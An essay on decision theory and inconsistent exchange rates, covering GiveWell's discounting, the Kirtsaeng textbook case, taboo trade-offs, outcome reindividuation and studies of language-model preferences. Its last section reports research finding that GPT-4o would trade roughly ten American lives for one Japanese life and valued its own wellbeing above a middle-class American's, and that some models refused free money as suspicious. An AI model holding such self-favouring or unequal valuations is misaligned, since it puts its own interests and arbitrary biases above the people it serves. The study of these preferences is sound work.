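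A funder who used both methods could make a pair of decisions like Alice's. It might give up 30 future doublings for people in Madagascar who will make $2,500 by then, to get 10 doublings now for people who make $500. It might then trade those 10 for 11 doublings in Côte d'Ivoire for people who make $2,500. It would end up with 11 doublings instead of 30 for people with the same income. GiveWell separately adjusts for the uncertainty of future benefits, but that adjustment alone would not justify such a large loss if the future benefits were certain.

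Using a single value of η would change which programmes look best. With η at 1 throughout, the worm treatment charity's rating would rise from 12.1 to 23.2, because the benefits of treatment last for decades. With η at 1.87 throughout, the charity's work in Madagascar would look 6.8 times as cost-effective as its work in Côte d'Ivoire, up from 2.3 times.

A GiveWell employee, commenting in a personal capacity, agreed that the inconsistency was undesirable but called it a practical compromise. A value of 1 is convenient because nobody has to measure recipients' incomes, and it fits most people's views about how to weigh health against income. A higher discount rate corrects for its tendency to overstate the value of making richer people even richer. The commenter also denied that the two methods systematically favour the rich, since the same reasoning can lead to the opposite conclusion.

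In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, Rethink Priorities had already noticed the conflict and recommended using the same η throughout. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) gathered expert opinions on that review in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, and the experts disagreed about how to treat the declining value of money. One expert thought the right discount rate probably differs between regions by at least 0.3 percentage points (*Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"*, 2026).

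A funder can use different discount rates in different countries while keeping a single η. If η is 1.87 everywhere, the reduction for rising incomes is 0.87 times the growth rate of incomes, which is 2.6% a year in a country growing at 3% and 0.9% in one growing at 1%. A funder who used both rates would be no more exposed to a loss than the agent that gives fewer apples for an orange when it has fewer apples.

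## Textbooks sold at two prices and the barriers between contexts

A charity can move money from one country to another with a bank transfer, but a company that charges different prices in two countries needs its goods to stay where it sold them. Otherwise, people can buy the goods where they are cheap and resell them where they are expensive. The US Supreme Court case *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons, Inc.* (2013) concerned a student who did this with textbooks.

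### The student and the publisher

Supap Kirtsaeng moved from Thailand to the United States in 1997 to study mathematics. He asked friends and family at home to buy English-language textbooks in Thai shops, where prices were low, and mail them to him. According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley and Sons* (2013), he sold the books on eBay, repaid his friends and family, and kept the profit. The books included more than 600 copies printed by the Asian subsidiary of John Wiley & Sons, an American publisher.

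Wiley's American and Asian editions were essentially equivalent, but the Asian edition of one physics textbook, for example, carried a notice that it was for sale only in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and that taking it elsewhere without permission was illegal. Wiley sued Kirtsaeng for copyright infringement in 2008. A jury awarded the company $600,000, or $75,000 for each of eight titles, and an appeals court upheld the award.

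The case concerned the *first-sale doctrine*, a rule in US copyright law that lets the owner of a lawfully made copy resell it without the copyright holder's permission. Another part of the same law restricts imports, and the lower courts had decided that the doctrine didn't protect copies made abroad. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the doctrine did protect them.

The majority worried that Wiley's reading of the law would affect far more than imported textbooks. Libraries, for instance, would probably have needed permission to lend many books printed overseas. The majority conceded that publishers would now find it harder to charge different prices in different countries, but found no basic principle of copyright law that entitled them to do so. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that Congress had meant to let copyright owners keep cheap foreign copies out.

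### Two groups of buyers

Wiley charged more for its textbooks in the United States because buyers there would pay more. A dollar from Bangkok was worth as much to the company as a dollar from Boston, so the two prices don't show that it valued money at two different rates. They reflect the different rates at which two groups of buyers would trade money for books.

Kirtsaeng didn't put Wiley through a money pump, because Wiley never bought a book back and had chosen the price of each copy it sold in Asia. Wiley only earned less than it would have if the books had stayed in Thailand and it had sold some American students the same book for more. Alice, by contrast, ended up with fewer apples than she started with.

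The case is useful because it shows what can happen to two prices when goods start to move between them. Suppose 100 people in one country will pay up to $100 for a textbook, 100 people in another will pay up to $20, and each copy costs $10 to make. If the markets are separate, the publisher charges each group the most it will pay and earns

100 × $90 + 100 × $10 = $10,000.

Now suppose resellers can buy as many copies as they like for $20 and move them at no cost. The publisher can't charge anyone more than $20, so it earns only 200 × $10 = $2,000. The other $8,000 goes to the first group, whose members each save $80.

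But the publisher can instead charge $100 everywhere. It then sells only to the first group and earns $9,000, more than it would at any other single price. The first group pays as much as before, and the second group gets no books. The publisher loses the $1,000 it used to earn from the second group, and nobody else gains it.

Linking two contexts can therefore end trade in one of them instead of bringing their rates together. In this example, the result depends on how much the groups differ in what they would pay. If the second group would pay $60, the publisher would earn $10,000 by charging everyone $60, more than the $9,000 from selling to the first group alone. Everyone would get the book, and members of the first group would save $40 each. Gabison (2020), in *The First Sale Doctrine and Foreign Sales*, gives similar examples where separate prices make society better off in one case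 and worse off in another.

### After the ruling

Some publishers responded much as the example predicts. TAA's *Does 'first sale' mean fewer sales?* (2013) reports that Cengage announced worldwide prices based on its American ones, and that Pearson seemed to be doing the same. The post comes from an association of textbook authors that had supported Wiley in court.

In *Written Statement of Stephen M. Smith* (2014), Wiley's chief executive told Congress that publishers had left some foreign markets completely, and that some now charged more abroad than students there could afford. He said at the hearing that charging the same price everywhere "effectively means withdrawal from certain markets" (House Judiciary Committee, *First Sale Under Title 17*, 2014). Smith was asking Congress to reverse the ruling, and he gave no figures for the sales or readers lost.

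He also denied that the ruling had made textbooks cheaper for American students. Price data are consistent with this. Gabison compared the growth of US textbook prices with that of college tuition between 2001 and 2018, and found no clear change after the ruling. In some analyses textbook prices grew more slowly afterwards, but the effect disappeared after adjusting for earnings and inflation.

We would expect that if publishers had raised their foreign prices or withdrawn, since the first group in the example pays $100 both before and after. But we would also expect it if too few people imported textbooks to make a difference. Without Thai prices from before and after the ruling, Gabison couldn't tell which explanation was right.

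Publishers also put up new barriers to replace the legal one. Wiley sold through distributors it trusted, and spent more on international editions with different problem sets. Such an edition is less useful to an American student whose teacher assigns problems by number. Jonathan Band, a lawyer for a coalition that defends resale rights, told the same hearing that publishers could also forbid foreign distributors to ship books to the United States, or send each country only enough copies to meet local demand.

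These barriers cost money. Smith complained that separate editions substantially increased Wiley's costs, and that students abroad often wanted the American version anyway. In the example, the publisher earns $10,000 from separate prices and $9,000 from its best single price, so it would pay up to $1,000 to keep the two markets fully apart.

### The cost of moving between contexts

Resellers, like anyone trying to exploit Alice's rates, can profit only if the gap is larger than the cost of moving between the contexts. That cost includes postage, import duties, the reseller's time and any legal risk. The jury's award against Kirtsaeng came to nearly $1,000 for each Wiley book he had imported, far more than anyone could hope to make by reselling a textbook. The Supreme Court removed that risk, but the ordinary costs of shipping and selling remained. As Gabison points out, a publisher can still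 charge more in the United States than in Thailand, as long as the difference doesn't exceed these costs.

The table uses the same two groups of 100 buyers, one that will pay $100 and one that will pay $20. Its figures apply if the publisher charges the second group $20 and the first group as much as it can without attracting resellers.

| Cost of moving one copy | Price for the first group | Profit from serving both groups | Publisher's best choice |
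|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $2,000 | Serve only the first group, at $100 |
| $40 | $60 | $6,000 | Serve only the first group, at $100 |
| $75 | $95 | $9,500 | Serve both groups |
| $80 or more | $100 | $10,000 | Serve both groups |

The publisher sells to both groups only if moving a copy costs at least $70. Below that, it earns more by selling only to the first group. Even a small drop in the cost of moving a copy, from $75 to $65, therefore means that the publisher stops selling to the second group.

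Some costs don't depend on how much the adversary moves. Suppose each trip between the market and Alice's home costs 12 apples, plus half an apple for each orange. If Alice buys oranges at 4 apples each and sells them at 2, with no spread, the adversary makes 1½ apples per orange before subtracting the fixed 12, so they need to trade more than 8 oranges to profit. If she never trades more than 5 at a time, her rates can stay inconsistent without attracting anyone.

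### How a link can fail

Sometimes no amount of spending lets an adversary trade between two contexts. This can happen in several ways besides an agent's refusal to make certain trades on principle, which the next section discusses.

- *Nothing carries over.* Someone who overpays for a railway station in one board game starts the next with the usual amount of money. If they sell the same station too cheaply in the second game, the two mistakes never add up.
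- *Nobody can resell the good.* One customer can't pass a haircut on to another. Publishers usually license e-books instead of selling them, so the first-sale doctrine doesn't apply. TAA also describes a ruling against ReDigi, a marketplace for used music downloads, soon after Kirtsaeng's victory. The court held that sending a file to a buyer makes a new copy, which the doctrine doesn't permit, even if ReDigi deletes the seller's copy.
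- *Each context occurs only once.* An adversary can then complete at most one round of trades, which may not cover the cost of a trip. A chain that has to return to an earlier context can't be completed at all. In the original fruit story, for example, Alice's loss becomes certain only with her second trade at home.
- *No adversary can reach both contexts.* A shop may sell only to local students, for example. But this barrier is weaker than it looks, because people can work together. Kirtsaeng didn't have to leave his university to shop in Thailand, because his friends and family could do it for him.

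A barrier that stops adversaries may not prevent all losses. The shopper with two budgets met no adversary, but still got less of both fruits than was possible, because the purchases from both shops went into one basket. An agent can rule out this kind of guaranteed loss only if the results of its own decisions don't add together.

### Average losses in separate contexts

Suppose the contexts are completely separate. A coin toss decides whether Alice will spend the day at the market or at home, and she will never be in this position again. She has 8 apples and 1 orange. At the market she will trade 4 apples for an orange, and at home she will trade an orange for 2 apples.

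| Result | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| She goes to the market and buys | 4 | 2 |
| She stays at home and sells | 10 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 7 | 1 |
| She refuses to trade in either place | 8 | 1 |

On average, Alice loses 1 apple and gains no oranges, but she never ends up with the average. If she goes to the market, she has more oranges than if she had refused, and if she stays at home, she has more apples. Refusing therefore dominates neither result, and nobody can be certain of profiting from her.

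A trader who deals with 1,000 people like Alice, each with their own coin, can be much more confident of a profit. About half will buy an orange and half will sell one, so the trader ends up with roughly as many oranges as before and about 1,000 more apples. The trader has linked the contexts by dealing with different people in each, although no single person was certain to lose.

The protection also disappears quickly if a single Alice tosses the coin every day and keeps her fruit. Buying one orange and selling another loses her 2 apples, whichever she does first. She avoids this loss over ten days only if all ten tosses land the same way, and the chance of that is 1 in 512.

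It is harder to say whether Alice is at fault if there is only one toss. Before the toss, she can choose among four policies: make both trades, only buy, only sell, or refuse both. Suppose an orange is worth the same number of apples to her at the market as at home. The table shows how much she gains or loses by trading in each place, for three possible values of an orange.

| Value of an orange | Result of buying at the market | Result of selling at home | Better policy than making both trades |
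|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apple | Loses 3 | Gains 1 | Only sell |
| 3 apples | Loses 1 | Loses 1 | Refuse both |
| 5 apples | Gains 1 | Loses 3 | Only buy |

For any fixed value we choose, another policy does better in at least one place and no worse in the other. This is true even if the coin is biased, as long as it can land either way. If Alice judges her policy in advance, and apples and oranges count the same in both places, she has a reason to change it even though nobody can be sure of exploiting her.

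*There are no coherence theorems* discusses a more general result of this kind, the Complete Class Theorem, which concerns policies that specify what to do after each possible observation. Under the theorem's assumptions, a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a probability above zero. Domination here involves comparing results across circumstances instead of across goods.

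The essay *Complete Class* presents the theorem as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory, one that relies more directly on the results of choices. The theorem needs no adversary or cycle of trades. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it gives no independent reason to have such preferences.

Alice can resist the criticism by refusing to judge her policy in advance. Once she is at the market, the coin has landed and the trade at home will never happen. Refusing to buy an orange won't save her an apple elsewhere, and 4 apples for an orange is a fair trade at her market rate. If she had decided before the toss to refuse, she could ask why that decision should still bind her, much as Gustafsson questioned plans whose original reasons no longer apply. This defence works better for a single toss than for a series, because in a series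 she starts tomorrow without the apples she gave up today.

She can also deny that apples are worth the same in both places. Suppose she can bake apples at home, which makes each one worth two of the raw apples she eats at the market, while an orange is worth the same to her in either place. The 4 apples she gives up at the market are then worth as much to her as the 2 she receives at home, so she loses no value even though she has one fewer apple on average.

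AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes a similar point about a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them if they wanted to see Paris.

Alice's defence likewise needs an actual difference between the two places, such as an oven. If they differ only in the stall's fine display, she could have seen before the toss that another policy was better.

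## Taboo trade-offs and contexts the agent keeps apart

An agent can keep two contexts apart by refusing to trade certain things at all, just as external barriers like postage and import rules can. Most people spend money on their friends, for example, but wouldn't accept money to end a friendship. They also expect other people to refuse such trades, and get angry with anyone who seems to consider them.

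### Anger at an administrator

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) measured this anger with a story about Robert, the hospital administrator whose budget later became an example of pricing lives consistently. They call a value *sacred* if a community treats it as infinitely important and so refuses to weigh it against ordinary things such as money. A *taboo trade-off* weighs a sacred value against an ordinary one, while a *tragic trade-off* weighs two sacred values against each other.

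Each of the 228 participants read one of eight versions of the story. In four versions, Robert could pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or spend the money on other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the other four, he had to choose which of two equally sick boys would receive the only available liver. The versions also differed in what he chose and in whether he decided quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought. Participants judged the decision on scales from 1 to 7, which the psychologists combined into a score for moral outrage.

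| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Other hospital needs over Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Johnny over other hospital needs | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |

When Robert thought for a long time before choosing, people were less angry if the choice was between two boys, but angrier if it was between a boy and money. The increase in anger was largest, at almost two points, when he chose to save Johnny, even though people approved of that choice.

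Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying that some relationships require us not to compare them with money. On this view, a father who works out how much money he would accept for his child has already failed as a father, even if he then refuses it.

People who had read about the taboo trade-off were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign (4.9 versus 4.1 on the same scale). The psychologists call this "moral cleansing", an attempt to remove the taint of having thought about the trade. They accept that the story may instead have made the need for donors seem more urgent.

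Taboos vary by community. In another of their experiments, students from campus political groups judged purchases of ordinary things, such as food and houses, and of things Americans can't legally sell, such as votes and organs. The illegal purchases outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists, but hardly bothered libertarians.

None of this shows that people's exchange rates are inconsistent. Each participant in the hospital experiment judged a single decision, and the story didn't say whether better equipment would save anyone.

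### How a refusal breaks the chain

An adversary can profit only from an agent that will buy something for more than it will sell it for. If the agent won't sell at any price, an adversary can't profit from its buying prices, however inconsistent they are.

Suppose a mother pays $900 for a car seat that lowers her child's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, but won't pay $100 for a smoke alarm that would lower it by 3 in 100,000. She pays $900 for a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the car but won't pay about $33 for the same reduction at home. To exploit this, an adversary would have to pay her about $40 to raise the child's risk by 1 in 100,000, then charge her nearly $900 to lower it again. She would refuse the first trade.

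The refusal has to cover indirect routes as well. Suppose a man would never sell his vote for cash, but will vote as his neighbour asks in return for help with moving house. If he would also accept $80 in place of the help, the neighbour can buy his vote for $80 in two steps.

If an agent blocks every such route, no closed chain of trades can cross the barrier, and the theorem about closed chains doesn't restrict what a vote is worth in dollars. The agent still needs consistent rates among the goods on each side. It can also trade across the barrier in one direction, as the mother does when she buys the car seat.

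Friendship hardly needs this protection. A paid companion isn't a friend, so someone willing to sell friendship would have nothing to deliver. But a kidney works equally well whether or not the patient paid for it, so only the law or the donor's refusal prevents the sale. The donor's refusal also rules out sales that might have benefited both people.

### Reasons for refusing

Refusing a trade protects an agent from exploitation whatever the motive, but whether the agent is at fault depends on the motive. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to turn down a trade that one prefers, all things considered. This criticism applies to someone who would like to sell their vote and refuses only to avoid exploitation, but not to someone who has a reason not to want the sale.

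The political philosopher Michael Walzer offered one such reason in his 1983 book *Spheres of Justice*. He argued that people who share a good should distribute it according to what it means to them. A vote expresses the equal standing of citizens, so a rich citizen shouldn't be able to buy extra votes. Every society therefore has "blocked exchanges", things that money can't buy. According to a reader's summary of the book, *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), these include human beings, officials' decisions, criminal justice, basic freedoms and exemption from military service.

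Psychologists give a similar account of taboos. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people asked to put a price on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question offensive as well as hard to answer. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a trade becomes taboo when it applies market rules where other rules belong. For example, families share the care of children, the state has the authority to call up soldiers, and each citizen gets one vote.

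The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) bases the refusal on how an individual values things. Anderson argued that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. We use a tool, but we respect a stranger and love a friend. Buying and selling treats a thing as something to use, so it is the wrong way to value a friend, however high the price. An agent that accepts this has no exchange rate between friendship and money, so it can't have inconsistent rates between them.

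Some people who want to block these markets disagree. Satz's *Noxious Markets* draws on several existing theories, including the view that markets corrupt certain goods, but develops a different approach. In a passage quoted in *Troy Jollimore on Markets and Morality*, Satz says the main problem with such markets is that they undermine the conditions people need to relate to one another as equals, especially when one side is desperate, rather than that they involve an inferior way of valuing goods.

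This gives a society a good reason to ban kidney sales, but it gives a financially comfortable person with two healthy kidneys less reason to refuse to sell one. Walzer's argument also depends on what a community thinks, and the libertarian students didn't share their classmates' view. Of the three arguments, Anderson's best explains why an agent might refuse to sell even where the law and the agent's neighbours would allow it.

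### When a shared budget links the contexts anyway

The mother refuses to sell safety, but she can still lose it because both purchases come out of her own money. If she had bought the smoke alarm instead of the car seat, her child would have been safer and she would have had $800 more. She could have worked this out without putting a price on her child's life, since she only had to compare one kind of safety with another.

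A shared budget links two contexts in this way when the agent can move money, time or another resource between them and both contribute to something it values. Robert's budget meets this condition if better equipment saves lives, as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* suggests. His choice is then a tragic trade-off between Johnny and unnamed patients.

But if the money would otherwise have paid for a more attractive lobby, Robert can spend any amount of it on Johnny without losing a life, so his refusal to compare the two does no harm. Votes also avoid this problem, because a citizen gets one vote in each election and can't save it for the next or spend it on anything else.

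It is hard to avoid ever trading a sacred value against other things. A mother who treated her child's safety as infinitely important would never drive the child to the cinema. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied people who say, for example, that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old forest. Asking them to think of counterexamples had some effect on these convictions. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with taboo trade-offs once someone has redescribed them as routine or tragic.

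The participants' anger in the hospital experiment may make it harder to find spending that could save more lives elsewhere. An administrator who wants to know whether $1,000,000 would save more children if spent another way has to think for longer, and people will judge him more harshly for taking that time, even if he then pays for the transplant.

### When the context is part of the good

An agent can also defend its different rates by saying that they apply to different goods. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and an orange from a shop. She also had an orange from a friend, but she left it on a bus. She trades the shop orange for 2 apples, then gives 4 apples to the person who found her friend's orange to get it back. She now has 6 apples and 1 orange.

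Alice has 2 fewer apples, but she hasn't returned to her starting point, because she has her friend's orange in place of the one from the shop. She has lost the apples for nothing only if we count just the fruit. An adversary also can't complete the cycle, because Alice won't pay 4 apples for a shop orange or sell her friend's orange for 2. Someone could pass off a shop orange as her friend's, but this would exploit her ignorance rather than her values.

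In a well-known example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest's choice depends on what other options she has. She sees one apple left in the bowl and politely takes nothing, but she would have taken one if there had been two. This violates most of the standard conditions for consistent choice, because adding a second apple shouldn't make the first one better than nothing if it was worse before. But the guest isn't confused, because she would like an apple and doesn't want to take the last one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices themselves, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

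### Telling real differences from excuses

The obvious objection is that this defence can excuse anything. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we count "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as two different things, the circle becomes an ordinary ranking:

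Fiat (over Renault) > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat (over Volkswagen).

The same trick works on any circle of preferences. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting it by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's later rule about sameness is much the same. Maurice's preferences between home, Rome and the mountains run in a circle because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. If it really is cowardly, he has good reason to count staying at home with that option and staying at home without it as two outcomes, and Broome's principle allows this.

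Broome's answer requires us to say that some preferences are irrational in themselves, even if they are consistent with all the agent's other preferences. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in denying this.

A more practical test is whether the agent, fully informed, would give something up to have the good in one context rather than the other. Sen's guest passes this test because, although she knows the apple would taste the same either way, she would pay a few cents to have a second one put in the bowl so that she could eat one without being rude. Alice also passes if she would give up an apple to have her friend's orange instead of an identical one from the shop.

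The higher price that England's health service pays for treating ultra-rare diseases is a less convincing case. NICE justifies it by the difficulty of developing medicines for so few patients. Suppose two medicines already exist, one for a rare disease and one for a common disease, and each would give a similar patient one more year of full health for the same money. The difficulty of developing the first medicine explains why its manufacturer wants a high price, but it doesn't make that patient's year a different good, so it is no reason to pay extra for that year.

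Paying more might encourage companies to develop other medicines, but then the health service is buying those future medicines as well. The service could also argue that people with rare diseases have a special claim to help. That argument might pass the test, but only if the service would favour them even when both treatments cost the same.

The philosopher James Dreier proposed a related test in 1996. He would ask Maurice to imagine staying at home without the cowardice, as if Rome were the only alternative, and to say whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects with the case of Mauricette. Her preferences form the same cycle, but because visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would answer no to Dreier's question, since she loves skiing and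 would rather be in the mountains than at home. Yet her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Asking about payment works better here, as long as the question is about Rome, because she would pay to visit Rome without having the option of staying at home.

Herb's case is harder. If he cares only about his return, he fails the test, because paying extra for one Fiat share over an identical one lowers that return. But if he hates owning Fiat shares that he chose over Volkswagen, and would pay to avoid it, the shares count as different goods under the test, although Broome could still call his hatred irrational. The test therefore allows some strange tastes, but it excludes people who claim that two goods are different yet won't pay anything for the difference.

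### Recent replies to Broome

Mamou thinks Broome asks too much of decision theory. The theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that this description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can say he has three options or four, but he can't say that both descriptions are complete. If the right number is three, his preferences are circular and therefore irrational. Deciding which description is right requires a separate theory, which nobody has yet developed. Filipović replies that this doesn't help with Herb, who will insist that the longer description is the complete one.

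Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find Broome's principle ambiguous. A preference might be rational because it fits the agent's other attitudes, or because those attitudes are themselves justified. On the first reading, we only need to know that Sen's guest is following a rule of politeness. On the second, we also need to know whether politeness is appropriate at this dinner. They also endorse Dreier's objection that a reason that could justify a choice may not be the agent's own. For example, a guest who leaves the last apple because she hasn't seen it isn't being polite. If they had to choose a principle, they would distinguish outcomes only where the agent actually prefers one to the other.

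In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) instead leave the apple as it is and treat politeness as a rule that removes the last apple from the options the guest may choose. They then apply modified versions of the standard conditions to the remaining options. This makes her restraint look more like a refusal to sell a vote than a special taste in apples. Baccelli and Mongin welcome the formal theory but point out that the guest passes the modified consistency test trivially, because when there is only one apple, the rule leaves her no option except going without.

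The most serious problem for this whole defence is that an agent can have good reasons for its preferences and still lose money. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a trader a little to go to Rome instead, and then a little more to stay at home. When the trader offers him the mountains again, staying at home would be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with the trip he started with.

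Broome compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Maurice was enjoying a holiday at home that involved no cowardice, and the trader took it away just by making an offer. Filipović finds this reply inadequate because the trader doesn't know anything that Maurice doesn't. If consistent preferences are supposed to protect people from exploitation, they should protect them from this. *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* (Filipović, 2023) argues that Mamou's supporters must either accept Broome's conclusions or stop using money pumps to justify the rules of rationality.

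Filipović's own solution is to describe goods only as things that people can choose and exchange regardless of the alternatives, and to accept that circular preferences are sometimes rational. A good's history can still be part of its description. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are different goods, because the difference remains regardless of what else is on offer.

By this standard, Alice's orange is better protected against arbitrage than Maurice's holiday. The orange remains her friend's gift whatever anyone offers her next, so she can refuse to sell it for less than she would pay to get it back. Maurice can't protect a holiday at home in the same way, because staying home can become cowardly when someone offers him the mountains.

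## Language models that price the same trade differently

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly make choices for people. A model that books travel has to weigh its user's time against money, and one that manages savings has to weigh return against risk. Researchers have begun to measure the rates at which models make these trades, and have found that the rates often change with the wording of the question.

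### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers put each question in both orders. They assumed that the value a model gives an outcome varies randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The chance that it chooses *x* over *y* is then

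Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A computer searched for the averages and variances that best explained each model's answers.

To find exchange rates, the researchers included different quantities of each good and fitted a curve of the form

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

to the results. Two quantities are worth the same to a model if their curves give them the same utility. By this method GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would give up roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

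These rates are disturbing but not inconsistent. A model that always traded lives at ten to one would be as safe from arbitrage as a hospital administrator who gives each group of patients a fixed weight. Cycles were also rare in the largest models, where they made up fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three preferences.

However, the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly, which suggests that its rate depends on the question. Mazeika and colleagues checked for such effects by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing them and placing them inside software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

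One exchange rate can change a lot even when the correlation across a long list is strong, because the curves are logarithmic. If two goods have the same *a*, the rate between them is *e* raised to the power (*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*. Reducing the gap between *b*₁ and *b*₂ by only 0.7*a* would change the rate from ten lives for one to five for one.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) directly challenges the result. GPT-4o rated its preferences between people from 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but answered "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

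This shows that the ranking of countries depends on the form of the question. It is weaker evidence about the ten-to-one rate, because the experiment averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates. A model forced to name someone might favour one country when it is otherwise indifferent, but that wouldn't explain giving up nine lives for one.

If the two formats produce different rates, a charity that used both to spend one budget could save fewer people in one country without saving more in another. One office might give up 10 American lives to save 2 Japanese lives, while another gives up 2 Japanese lives to save 3 American lives. Together they would save 7 fewer Americans and no more Japanese. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries also shifts with its deployment context, so two offices might get different rankings even from the same format.

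It is less clear how far such rankings guide what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), models did no better at a task when they learned that success would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly than when it would bring about one they had ranked low. But an adversary only needs a model to accept a trade, and models' choices seem to follow the rankings more closely than their effort does. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested gave their top-ranked answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire.

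### Prices for waiting, hotel rooms and flights

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested a more everyday trade. Six models acted as a user's assistant and accepted or refused offers of money for putting up with a delay, a walk, hunger or pain. A model's price was the sum it would accept half the time. For an hour's wait before an appointment, prices ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

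The table shows how small changes to the question affected three of the models.

| Version of the question | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x22B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €5.32 | €7.95 | €11.09 |
| User writes in the first person | €2.49 | €2.93 | €6.74 |
| Model explains its reasoning first | €3.23 | €0.55 | €10.50 |
| Appointment is with a doctor | €5.82 | €31.98 | €7.95 |
| Appointment is with a lawyer | €8.90 | €2.10 | €12.60 |

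Some of these changes might be reasonable. A delay in seeing a doctor can be worse than other delays, so the two may be different goods. It is much harder to justify halving the value of an hour because the user wrote "I" instead of letting someone else describe the situation.

Every model also refused or undervalued free money in at least one of the four scenarios. Some turned down €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, an offer that an agent that takes every certain gain would accept. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. People use a similar rule to protect themselves from scams.

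In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose one hotel room from each of 240 pairs, and worked out from the choices how much each feature was worth. Based on its choices, access to the hotel's club was worth HK$1,874 to Llama 3.3 70B when the description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the description mentioned only the club, the value fell to HK$864.

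Part of this fall makes sense, because a club that includes breakfast is worth more than one that might not. Showing the models three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room also raised the price they put on club access, by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An assistant should spend more freely for a guest who likes luxury, but three choices are weak evidence for a tenfold increase.

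Two prices are easier to call inconsistent when the user and the goods stay the same. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) kept both fixed in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, which tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model read a description of a user's tastes and estimated the most that user would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel room. In separate sessions, the model compared two offers and estimated how much the price of the second would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

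If the user would pay *u* for an item priced at *p*, and *v* for another priced at *q*, the answer to the second kind of question should be

(*v* − *q*) − (*u* − *p*).

The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. The two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of the comparisons, depending on the model. For each model, the methods clearly ranked different offers higher in 1 to 6 of the 48 comparisons. These last cases resemble people's preference reversals between bets.

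Ford and colleagues also looked for the single set of prices that came closest to fitting all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The researchers warn against reading much into the difference, because they arranged the hotel questions differently.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found fewer problems when they offered twelve models a choice between investments. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return might vary. No model preferred an investment with both a lower expected return and more risk than the alternative. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C between 86% of the time (Claude 4.5 Haiku) and 100% of the time (several other models).

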